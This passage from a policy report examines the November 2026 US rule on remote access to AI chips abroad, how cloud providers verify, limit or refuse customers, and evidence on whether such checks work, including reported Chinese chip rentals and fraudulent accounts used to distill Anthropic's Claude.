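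In the earlier example, Larkfield Analytics, a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, rented chips through Straits Compute, a Malaysian reseller. Straits rented them from a US provider's data center in Malaysia. Suppose Larkfield wants 1,000 H100s, which total 15.8 million TPP, and the US provider orders new servers to supply them.

When the server builder asks about customer checks, the provider can show the results of its check on Straits. Those results would probably have been enough under the 2024 proposal. Under the November rule, the builder also has to worry about indirect access, so it asks who will use the compute.

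If Straits hands over Larkfield's full ownership chain, the builder learns that the ultimate parent is in China. The builder then needs a license for the shipment unless the provider limits Larkfield and any other restricted users to less than the threshold. A limit of 700 H100s would leave a little room for error.

If Straits refuses to identify its users, the provider can't tell the builder what it needs to know, and the builder has a red flag. Straits may only be protecting its customer list, but its refusal still gives the builder a reason not to supply the servers and the provider a reason to look for a reseller that will identify its users.

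The worst outcome for the rule's purpose is that Straits relays a false statement that Larkfield's founder in Singapore owns the whole company. The servers will probably ship unless someone checks this against the Singapore register, which lists a Luxembourg holding company as the shareholder.

### Customers who change after delivery

A seller's knowledge matters at the time of the sale. After that, responsibility falls mainly on whoever has the chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)", its term for a change in the use or user of goods within a foreign country. The chips can therefore need a new authorization even if they stay in the same rack with the same operator.

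Suppose a Chinese-owned tenant rents 500 H100s and asks for another 300. The data center operator would need a license before agreeing, even if it had bought the chips secondhand and had never dealt with the original exporter. A change of ownership could also trigger the license requirement. If a Chinese company bought a Singapore tenant that already rented 1,000 H100s, the tenant's ultimate parent would then be in a restricted country, even though nothing in the data center had changed. The operator might not find out until its next check.

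Sellers that ship without a license must tell the buyer about this in writing and tell it to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. Operators then have to track their restricted customers' aggregate TPP, which few would have had reason to calculate before. Katten recommends tracking it for each group of related customers across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that prohibit unauthorized resale and let the operator audit, suspend or terminate a customer.

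BIS can also notify a company that particular shipments need a license because of the risk of a restricted use, even if the company had not noticed the risk.

### The 90-day deadline

Some data centers were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days, a deadline that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates as 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough, so operators also depend on how quickly BIS decides. The rule allowed only 30 days for shipments already on their way, until 19 December 2026.

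An operator that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions", but it is unclear which rule the operator would have broken. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that a license would lift. BIS also applies the deadline to a "significant volume" of compute without defining the term. A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), considers it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

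The exception for recommender systems is also unclear. Under the rule's text, they need no license if the seller files its report, but Katten points out that the preamble appears to give existing operators who serve such systems only 90 days before they need a license. A data center that runs product recommendations for a Chinese online shop may therefore want to ask BIS before relying on the exception.

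### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

For these five countries, BIS now requires a license for advanced AI chips regardless of who will use them, because it believes the risk of diversion to restricted companies is too high. In reviewing applications, BIS will consider US security and foreign policy, the country's own export controls and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

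Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if the supplier files monthly reports with BIS. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the type, TPP and number of chips. Officials can use the reports to see where the hardware went, but they learn much less about who rents it afterwards.

The exemption gives American operators an advantage. Straits Compute would need a license to buy even one server for its own data center in Malaysia, while the US provider would not need one merely because of the location. The provider would still have to answer the server builder's questions about its own customers, because the worldwide data-center control applies to American operators too.

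BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter license requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system, and that companies involved could end up on the Entity List. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, around the time of the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These disclosures could help a chip seller estimate how many chips a site has, but they would not identify who rents them.

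### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Shenzhen company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this license requirement, although sanctions or other restrictions might still apply. The rule also does not cover rentals below the threshold. It does not appear to add up a company's rentals from unconnected providers, so a restricted company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of three such providers.

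The rule contains no general duty to check customers. A German company with no ties to restricted countries does not need a clean record or a safety audit to rent any number of chips. The data center has to find out enough to rule out a restricted owner or beneficiary, but it does not have to ask whether the company has attacked anyone's servers or how it tests its models. The rule has little in common with the Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024, as the comparison below shows.

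| | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | US cloud providers, and foreign resellers through them | Sellers of chips and servers, and whoever holds the hardware abroad |
| Which customers matter | Foreign customers of any size | Restricted companies with access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Which services it covers | US providers' services, but not those of their foreign subsidiaries | Data centers outside the United States |
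| What they have to find out | The customer's identity and beneficial owners | The customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, other ownership or control from restricted countries, and who benefits from the compute |
| What happens if information is missing | The provider follows its own procedure for refusing or closing the account | The seller has to presume that it needs a license, unless it can resolve the doubt |

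An American company's data center in Malaysia might therefore fall under the 2026 rule, but the 2024 proposal would not cover it if a foreign subsidiary ran it. The company's data center in Virginia would fall under the 2024 proposal but not the 2026 rule. Even if Commerce finalized the 2024 proposal, some foreign providers could still rent small amounts of compute to customers they had never identified.

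### The older control and its 50% test

BIS also announced that an existing export control covers some remote access. The control, which BIS traces to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Many companies thought this covered only chips that such an entity would receive, so they believed they could lawfully install chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers.

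In the preamble to the November rule, BIS writes that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments to the restricted companies themselves. It says the control also applies if a restricted company buys the chips, even indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center's compute. BIS defines a primary user as one with more than 50% of the total.

This test measures a share, so it can catch sites that are too small for the new threshold:

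- A data center has 600 H100s and rents 350 to a Chinese company. This is only 5.5 million TPP, but it is 58% of the site's compute, so the older control would apply on BIS's reading.
- A data center has 10,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to a Chinese company. This is only 10% of the site's compute, but it is 15.8 million TPP, so the new control would apply.

A chip count that resolves a red flag under the new threshold therefore isn't enough for the older control. A seller supplying a small data center would still want to know whether one restricted company uses most of it.

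BIS tells companies that have violated the older control to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centers "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed for three years without companies noticing. A company that discloses an old rental arrangement would be giving BIS evidence of a violation under a reading of the law that a court might reject. But if it stays silent and a court sides with BIS, it could be worse off than if it had disclosed. Katten advises companies to talk to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

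### The dispute over BIS's authority

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500. BIS also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to remote access to controlled technology through the cloud. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law to regulate such access.

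BIS calls the November rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. That is reasonable for chips shipped to a data center, since BIS has long required licenses for goods going to a prohibited use. Unlike the earlier opinions, which concerned the provider of the service, this part of the rule concerns the seller of the hardware. A chip seller can break a condition on its shipment even if renting out the chips is not itself an export.

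The argument is weaker when the chips are already installed. If a data center accepts a new Chinese tenant, nothing crosses a border and the operator may keep full control of the hardware. BIS can require a license only by treating the change of use as a transfer. In practice, that comes close to licensing the service BIS had said it did not regulate. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

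The Remote Access Security Act could settle much of this. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, presented the vote as the end of geographic limits on US controls, but the bill had not become law by 18 November. If Congress has not passed it when the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Data centers with Chinese customers would still have to meet the February deadline, unless BIS changed the rule or a court suspended it.

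## Deciding to refuse, limit or suspend a customer

Under the November rule, a data center operator that can't establish who owns a customer may have trouble buying chips. Refusing the customer would solve that problem, but limiting it to 700 H100s or spending another week asking questions might also work. The right choice depends mostly on why the check failed and how much harm the customer could do before the operator learns more.

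### Matching the response to the failure

| What the provider finds | Reasonable first response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A blurred or expired document | Ask again, or offer another way to verify | Refuse if the customer stops answering |
| An owner it can't trace | Cap the number of chips | Refuse any order above the cap |
| Unclear funding for a large order | Ask who is paying | Refuse if the customer won't explain |
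| Use that doesn't fit the stated purpose | Ask for an explanation and monitor more closely | Suspend the workload, and report it if the law allows |
| An attack coming from the account | Suspend the affected machines at once | Close the account if the customer was responsible |
| A confirmed match with a list that bars the customer | Refuse | Follow any legal duty to freeze assets or report |

A cap on a customer's compute works when the risk grows with the amount of compute, so it does little against a hacker. The provider should cap the number of chips for export control, because the US threshold limits the rate of computing. It should cap chip-hours for a safety threshold counted in FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP.

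Closer monitoring is useful only if the provider has already decided what findings would lead it to limit or suspend the customer. Otherwise, monitoring postpones that decision while the customer still has access to the chips.

How quickly a provider has to act also varies. In the US Chamber of Commerce's comments, Voci cites 2023 figures from the security company CrowdStrike. After breaking into one machine, attackers took 62 minutes on average to move to others, and the fastest took two minutes. A provider that waits a day for the customer's explanation will be too late to stop attackers who move this fast. However, the customer may be a victim too, so the provider should try to suspend only the affected machines and restore them once the customer has secured them.

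A suspicious training run is usually less urgent, because it takes weeks and the provider can stop it at any point. Suspending a legitimate run by mistake is also expensive. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour per H100, suspending 10,000 of them for a week wastes about $3.4 million. The provider should at least let the customer save the partly trained model before suspending the run.

Suspending a reseller also cuts off its honest customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) nevertheless proposed closing the accounts of foreign resellers that made no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, and asked commenters what contractual difficulties this would cause. While it investigates, a provider could reduce the harm by stopping the reseller from adding customers.

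Reporting a customer to the authorities makes sense when the provider can't resolve a suspicion itself, since investigators may know things that it doesn't. But a sudden refusal can warn the customer that somebody is investigating. US law prohibits banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports, and investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open. Cloud providers have no general duty to file such reports. In 2024, the US Commerce Department asked whether they should have to report red flags to the government.

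### Why the same screen works better on large customers

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 customers, 100 of them malicious. Its screening software flags 90% of the malicious customers and 1% of the others. The provider then applies the same software to a separate group of 2,000 very large customers, 20 of whom are prohibited under export rules. Staff review every flag, confirming 95% of the correct ones and clearing 95% of the mistaken ones.

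| | All customers | Very large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious or prohibited | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,999 | About 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 48% |
| Correctly flagged after review | About 86 | About 17 |
| Wrongly flagged after review | About 500 | About 1 |
| Share correct after review | 15% | 95% |

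The software is equally accurate in both groups. The results differ because one customer in 10,000 is malicious in the first group, while one in 100 is prohibited in the second.

If the provider automatically refused everyone the software flagged in the first group, it would turn away 111 innocent customers for each malicious one. That would make sense only if accepting a malicious customer did more than 111 times as much harm as refusing an innocent one. This is possible, since some attacks do a lot of damage and a hobbyist who is refused can often rent a server elsewhere. But the provider could get most of the benefit of refusing flagged customers by asking them for better evidence instead.

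Even among the very large customers, automatic refusal would turn away about 1.1 innocent customers for each prohibited one, so more than half of refusals would be mistakes, and each mistake would hurt a company that needs thousands of chips. At an hour per flag, one person could review all 38 flags in about a week, and staff could then refuse with reasonable confidence. The 10,089 flags in the first group would take one person more than five years, and most of the flags left after review would still be wrong.

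These results depend on the numbers assumed. If only two of the very large customers were prohibited, about 8% of the software's flags would be correct. Prohibited companies that can afford thousands of chips can probably also afford good lawyers and several holding companies, so the software might catch fewer than 90% of them. The two prohibited customers it misses in the example could each rent a great deal of compute.

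Refusal is easiest to defend when the customer is large and a person has reviewed the case. A provider can also refuse a small customer that it has confirmed is under sanctions or has caught attacking others, because it has direct evidence about that customer.

### Mandatory refusal, with or without a threshold

FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that the law should keep foreign adversaries from using American chips, whether they buy or rent them. The advocacy group wants to prohibit their remote access, require cloud providers to run KYC controls, and give officials clear authority to enforce the rules. Its position implies that providers should refuse everyone they can't verify, though it does not say so, because a barred company could otherwise rent chips by not answering the provider's questions.

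Commerce used a similar argument in 2024 when it rejected a blanket exemption for small businesses. It thought that even small gaps could let attackers reach an entire network.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that people would in effect need a license to use the internet. It said providers might have to refuse people under repressive governments who have good reasons to hide their names. A supporter of mandatory refusal could reply that an unverified customer can usually fix the problem by producing a document, whereas a customer refused on suspicion may have no way to disprove it. This reply is good for a company ordering 1,000 GPUs but much weaker for a dissident renting a $5 server to get around censorship, because producing the document may be dangerous.

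Egan and Heim would avoid most such cases by requiring full checks only above a compute threshold. They argue that a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers would reduce American companies' market share and push China to rely on its own chips or find access elsewhere. They propose that the government learn how Chinese companies use rented compute and restrict access further if it finds a serious risk. Until then, only companies on the US Entity List would need a license above the threshold.

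Two cases show how much this differs from FDD Action's position. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signatories cite press reports about both in a letter to the Senate. The Chinese company Tencent reportedly secured access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. If these were B200s, they would total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold in the November rule. Another Chinese company, iFlytek, reportedly used cloud providers to reach chips it could not buy. iFlytek has been on the Entity List since 2019, so under Egan and Heim's scheme it would have needed a license for a large enough rental. Tencent was not on the list when its deal was reported. If the scheme had covered Datasection, the rental would have been recorded and perhaps reported to the government, but Datasection would not have had to refuse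 it.

Supporters of a stricter law could say that Tencent would have trained its models by the time officials had studied its use of rented compute. Egan and Heim's point that a provider can cut off rented access at any time only partly answers this, because cutting off access does not take back a finished model.

Egan and Heim would rely on other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring, for small customers who want to attack someone or train a specialized but dangerous model. The base-rate example partly supports this approach, because a mandatory screen of every small account would mostly flag innocent people.

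### Reports, abuse programs and government decisions

A government could instead require providers to report certain customers but let those customers keep renting chips. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, took this approach to foreign customers who trained large AI models. Officials would have learned about the training without asking providers to judge whether it was dangerous, and a customer reported by mistake would have lost nothing immediately.

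Reports help only if someone reads them in time. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. If the provider in the example reported every flagged customer, officials would get 10,089 reports, 90 of them about malicious customers. Reporting only very large customers would avoid this volume. The government would also need the power to order a pause, because otherwise it might know that a prohibited company was training a model but be unable to stop it. Customers who know that providers report them may also split their orders to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim note that bank customers became more evasive after a large fine in the 1980s made American banks take their reporting duties seriously.

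Industry groups prefer programs in which providers detect and stop abuse themselves. Voci wants government and industry to agree on best practices, and would exempt providers that follow them from having to check customers' identities. The coalition says an attacker on a rented server is in one way less dangerous than one on his own laptop, because the provider can watch the server and shut it down. It also cites a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which recommended developing a framework of best practices before considering mandatory identity checks.

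This is a strong argument about hacking, but it doesn't apply to export controls, because a provider can't learn who owns a customer from an abuse program. Voluntary programs also depend on providers wanting to find abuse. Voci warns that legal and reputational worries can discourage small businesses from looking for it. He would encourage them with support and clear benchmarks instead of new penalties. This approach might work for providers that already care about abuse, but probably not for those that profit from ignoring it.

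The remaining option is for providers to exclude only customers whom a government has excluded. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports this kind of government role, though it does not say in its letter whether providers should also refuse customers on their own judgment. It asks the Senate to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, and describes the bill as creating no new restrictions. FDD Action writes that the same bill would stop adversaries from reaching the technology remotely. The letter's description seems more accurate, since BIS would still have to decide which access to restrict.

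When the government decides whom to exclude, every provider follows the same rule. Voters can also hold the government responsible for that rule, which matters more when a few companies provide most of the compute. But officials act slowly, and Commerce has not used its power to bar accounts. They may also exclude customers because of trade policy. A provider that has caught a customer attacking a hospital can't wait for a notice in the Federal Register. It could suspend the account at once under its own terms and leave lasting, industry-wide exclusion to the government.

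### How liability changes the decision

Suppose a small account earns a provider $500 a year, and the provider must pay $250,000 if the customer turns out to be malicious. On average, the provider loses money by keeping any account with more than a 0.2% chance of being malicious. In the base-rate example, 0.9% of flagged accounts are malicious, so the provider would close them all, including 9,999 innocent ones. If reviewing an account also costs more than the account earns, the provider may drop an entire class of customers, which is known as de-risking.

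The 2024 proposal would penalize providers for breaking its rules, so a provider that ran a proper check and still accepted an impostor should not be penalized. But the proposal does not specify in detail what a proper check involves, so the coalition asked for a safe harbor, which would protect providers from penalties if they followed a defined procedure. A safe harbor would remove much of the pressure to refuse small customers. It could also lead providers to ignore obvious warning signs that the procedure does not cover, so it should not protect a provider that knew something was wrong.

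A flat penalty has the opposite effect on large customers. If a tenant pays $50 million in rent, of which $10 million is profit, a $250,000 fine is small even if the tenant has a 48% chance of being prohibited. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the proposal, allows a fine of twice the value of the transaction when that exceeds $250,000. The maximum fine here would then be $100 million, which would give the provider good reason to investigate or refuse.

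Uncertain rules make operators more likely to refuse customers they could lawfully serve. National Law Review reports that BIS claims some remote access has been illegal since 2023. An operator might turn customers away in case BIS later reads the current rules more broadly, since few operators will want to test BIS's authority in court.

Providers face much less liability for refusing someone by mistake than for accepting someone by mistake. Counting refusals is one way to make these incentives less lopsided. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to tell Commerce every year how often they refused to open an account because they couldn't verify a foreign customer. If one provider refused 5% of applicants and a similar one refused 0.5%, officials could ask why. They would still need to check a sample of the refusals, because a high rate may just mean that a provider attracts more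 impostors.

### Two decisions by Microsoft

Microsoft suspended one customer over sanctions in 2025 and withdrew some services from another over that customer's conduct. Both cases show how such decisions work in practice, though neither was about an unverified customer.

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49%. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to services including Outlook email and Teams. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. The company accused Microsoft of acting on its own interpretation of EU law and blocking access to data and products that Nayara had paid for. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and by 30 July Microsoft had restored the services.

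Microsoft had some reason for caution, because it does a lot of business through companies in the EU, which have to follow EU sanctions. It never explained in detail why it suspended the services or why it restored them, so outsiders can't tell whether its lawyers changed their minds or it found a lawful way to continue. That it restored them so quickly suggests it could have taken a few days to work this out before suspending them. The suspension cut a large refiner off from its own email, and nothing in public reports suggests that acting immediately prevented any harm.

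The other case began on 6 August 2025, when *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken them. Microsoft commissioned another review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Other services, including cybersecurity, continued.

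Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, such as those showing how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. They could confirm that the ministry stored a lot of data, but not what the data was, so Microsoft needed journalists' sources to know what to look for. A provider that only measures use would probably have noticed nothing wrong with a paying government customer.

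The partial withdrawal was more proportionate than cutting off the whole ministry, but it could not stop the unit from keeping the recordings elsewhere. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved them out of the Dutch data center within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted.

### What a refused customer can claim

A rejected applicant usually has no contract with the provider, and so no contractual right to an explanation. An existing customer's rights depend on the provider's terms and are often weak. In January 2021, AWS suspended Parler, a social network, for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, finding that other clauses allowed AWS to suspend or end it immediately. A company that depends on rented compute and is large enough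 to negotiate might therefore ask for a notice period, a named contact for disputes and time to retrieve its data.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which treats cloud computing as a form of hosting, gives customers somewhat more. Under Article 17, a host that suspends a customer over illegal content, or content that breaks its terms, must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual basis, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. A customer suspended for hosting a fake bank page could claim such a statement. But the article concerns information that customers have put on the service, so it might not cover a customer suspended because the provider couldn't trace its owner, or an applicant who never got an account and so has put no information there.

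The act's appeal rights are narrower, because its free internal complaints procedure and out-of-court dispute bodies are only for users of online platforms, which spread content to the public. Ordinary compute rental isn't such a platform, so most cloud customers would have to use the provider's own complaints procedure or go to court. Individuals, but not companies, may also have a right under EU data protection law to have a person review a significant decision made by software alone.

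In the United States, a cloud provider can generally refuse a customer without giving a reason. Constitutional due process limits the government, not a private company's choice of customers. But a provider can't refuse someone because of race, which courts have interpreted to include ancestry, so one that rejected American applicants because their names looked Chinese could face a civil rights claim. If a provider turned an individual away because of a consumer report from a credit bureau, it would normally have to name the bureau and explain how to dispute the report. Whether this requirement covers a particular identity check depends on what data the check uses, and companies that sell such checks may design them to fall outside the law.

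Voci argued for the Chamber that if Commerce withdrew a provider's exemption from identity checks, it should explain its evidence in writing and let the provider fix the problem first. A provider could give its own customers a similar explanation and chance to fix the problem, except when advance notice would help an attacker or break the law.

When a government makes the decision, it usually follows a formal procedure, but the customer may have no part in it. A company on the Entity List can ask BIS to take it off the list. If BIS intends to deny an export license, it tells the applicant, who normally has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial. For the 1,000 H100s that Larkfield wanted to rent through Straits, the applicant would probably be the server builder. If the builder decided not to appeal, Larkfield would lose the chips without having had a right to respond.

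## Whether the checks stop the customers they are aimed at

Refusing Larkfield would achieve little if it could rent the same chips from another provider a week later. Few cloud providers have run thorough checks for long enough to know how often refused customers do this. Banks and the firms that set up companies have had rules on identifying customers for decades, and researchers have tested whether they comply.

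### An experiment with 3,773 company-formation firms

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects authorities to be able to find out who really owns a company. In practice, they usually depend on the firm that set up the company, because few official registers hold the owner's identity documents.

Around 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that set up companies ask customers for identity documents. They sent 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. A typical email asked for a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which identity documents the firm would need. A reply met the standard only if the firm wanted a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the replies, 48% did not meet this standard, including 22% that asked for no identification.

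The researchers varied the customer's profile at random. The low-risk customer came from a country such as Sweden. A second came from a country with widespread corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third came from a country that firms might associate with terrorism, such as Lebanon, and worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only a few US firms.

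| Firm's response, as a share of emails sent | Low-risk customer | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company with no ID | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Asked for some ID, but not a certified copy | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for certified ID | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

About a third of the firms that replied asked for certified ID, and the share was similar for every customer profile. Riskier customers got fewer replies, and because the researchers assigned the profiles at random, some firms were probably screening out risky customers by ignoring them. But most of the non-replies had nothing to do with risk, since 91% of the international firms that had never replied also ignored a harmless follow-up.

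Across all the profiles, 8.4% of emails in the international sample produced an offer with no ID. If firms decide independently, a customer who writes to 25 of them has about an 89% chance of getting at least one such offer. A few careless firms can therefore make the careful firms' checks much less effective.

Results varied widely by country. In eight countries, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, no firm offered a company without asking for ID. A customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get such an offer, but only about eight in rich countries. In the separate US sample, 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified ID. The United States did not license or regulate these firms, so this result is partly evidence of what happens when firms have no enforceable duty to check.

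Reminding firms of the FATF's rules made no significant difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Mentioning the US tax authority to American firms had more effect, cutting offers without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms may have taken the tax authority more seriously because it could actually investigate them. But when a customer in the international sample offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of firms asking for certified ID fell from 18.9% to 14.2%.

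The researchers recorded what firms asked for by email. They did not buy any companies or send forged passports, so they could not learn how many impostors would have passed a full check. Their results show only whether firms carry out a check, and the share of bad customers stopped could be considerably lower than the share of firms that check.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports initial results from a second round in 2020 and 2021. Many countries had tightened their rules by then, but firms did not seem to do better, and may have done worse. In 2019, the FATF's executive secretary complained that checking had too often become "a tick-box process". The most encouraging finding is that offshore centers, which had tightened their laws under pressure from larger countries, did better than those countries in the first round.

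Banks may be somewhat more careful. *Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2025) found that banks responded to the risk associated with a customer's country and were not easily swayed by the prospect of more revenue, but these effects were small.

A government that required cloud providers to check customers could test the providers in much the same way. It could send them applications with randomly assigned owners, countries and order sizes, and see which ones led to questions. This would show better how well the rule was working than counting the providers that had a written program.

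### How much criminal money authorities intercept

Another measure of the banking rules is how much criminal money authorities seize. An article on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz cites a 2011 United Nations estimate that authorities intercept 0.2% of criminal funds worldwide, and a 2016 Europol estimate of 1.1% in Europe. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect of the rules on criminal finances below 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimate that authorities recover about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds a year.

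These figures are rough. Pol describes the data as poorly validated, and nobody knows how much money criminals make. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026) gives the long-standing estimate that illicit finance amounts to 2–5% of world output. If world output is $100 trillion, that is $2–5 trillion, so recovering $3 billion would mean intercepting 0.06–0.15% of it. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, authorities would be recovering less than 2% of criminal money.

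A better objection is that the interception rate leaves out much of what the checks are for. If a bank turns away a drug dealer, there is no money to seize, so the refusal adds nothing to the rate. The rate also omits crimes that people gave up as too risky and cases that police solved with help from bank records. Slow courts or poor cooperation between countries can also lower the rate. Even *Uncomfortable truths?*, a paper that calls the current system almost completely ineffective, treats interception as an interim proxy for effectiveness.

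The wider evidence is not very encouraging either. El Khoury writes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed money laundering, which has roughly kept pace with the world economy. Money laundering might have grown faster without the checks, but nobody can observe that. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the US system "far from effective", though they acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

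A money launderer can split a sum into many small bank payments, but a company that wants 10,000 connected chips has to place a conspicuous order with one of relatively few suppliers. The poor record of bank checks is therefore more reason to doubt the screening of small cloud accounts than the screening of very large customers.

### Chinese companies that rented restricted chips abroad

Press reports describe deals in third countries that gave several Chinese companies access to chips they could not have bought for use in China. The table compares three of these deals with the November 2026 rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP, assuming every chip has the speed of a B200.

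| Chinese company | Provider | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Datasection, a Japanese company | A significant portion of 15,000 | Up to 45 |
| INF Tech | A company in Jakarta, Indonesia | About 2,300 | 7 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | About 36,000 (planned) | 108 |

Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips* reports that Datasection won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from a single customer, which the *Financial Times* identified as Tencent. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that works on AI for finance and health, used 32 racks of Nvidia servers in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

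The ByteDance deal is the largest. The *Wall Street Journal* put its cost at more than $2.5 billion, as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* and other outlets reported in March 2026. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 36,000 B200s would take about 36 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. The Decoder also reported that ByteDance was discussing further capacity in Indonesia.

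These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the ByteDance figures describe a plan. The deals also aren't evidence that customer checks fail, because no rule was thought to require the providers to refuse them. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Tencent's arrangement as consistent with the rules at the time. BIS has since claimed that an older control already covered some rentals of this kind.

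Aolani presumably knew who its customer was, so a check would have stopped the deal only if a rule had specified what Aolani should do with the result. The November rule now gives sellers and operators a reason to act on the result of a check, but it has been in force for only a few weeks, too short a time to judge its effect.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

Companies that sell access to AI models offer a better test of weak identity checks. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In 2026, it accused several Chinese AI developers of using Claude anyway, through accounts opened under false pretenses. It said they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Developers often use distillation legitimately on their own models.

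| Published | Developers accused | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through about 25,000 accounts |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | More than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts |
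| September 2026 | Moonshot | More than 23 million exchanges between May and July |

The first figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figures come from a letter to two US senators, which Kundu describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (2026). The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That month, Anthropic also accused five developers besides Alibaba and Moonshot of similar campaigns. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice.

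Closing accounts did not end the campaigns. In February, Anthropic wrote that new accounts replaced the ones it banned, and that one resale network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

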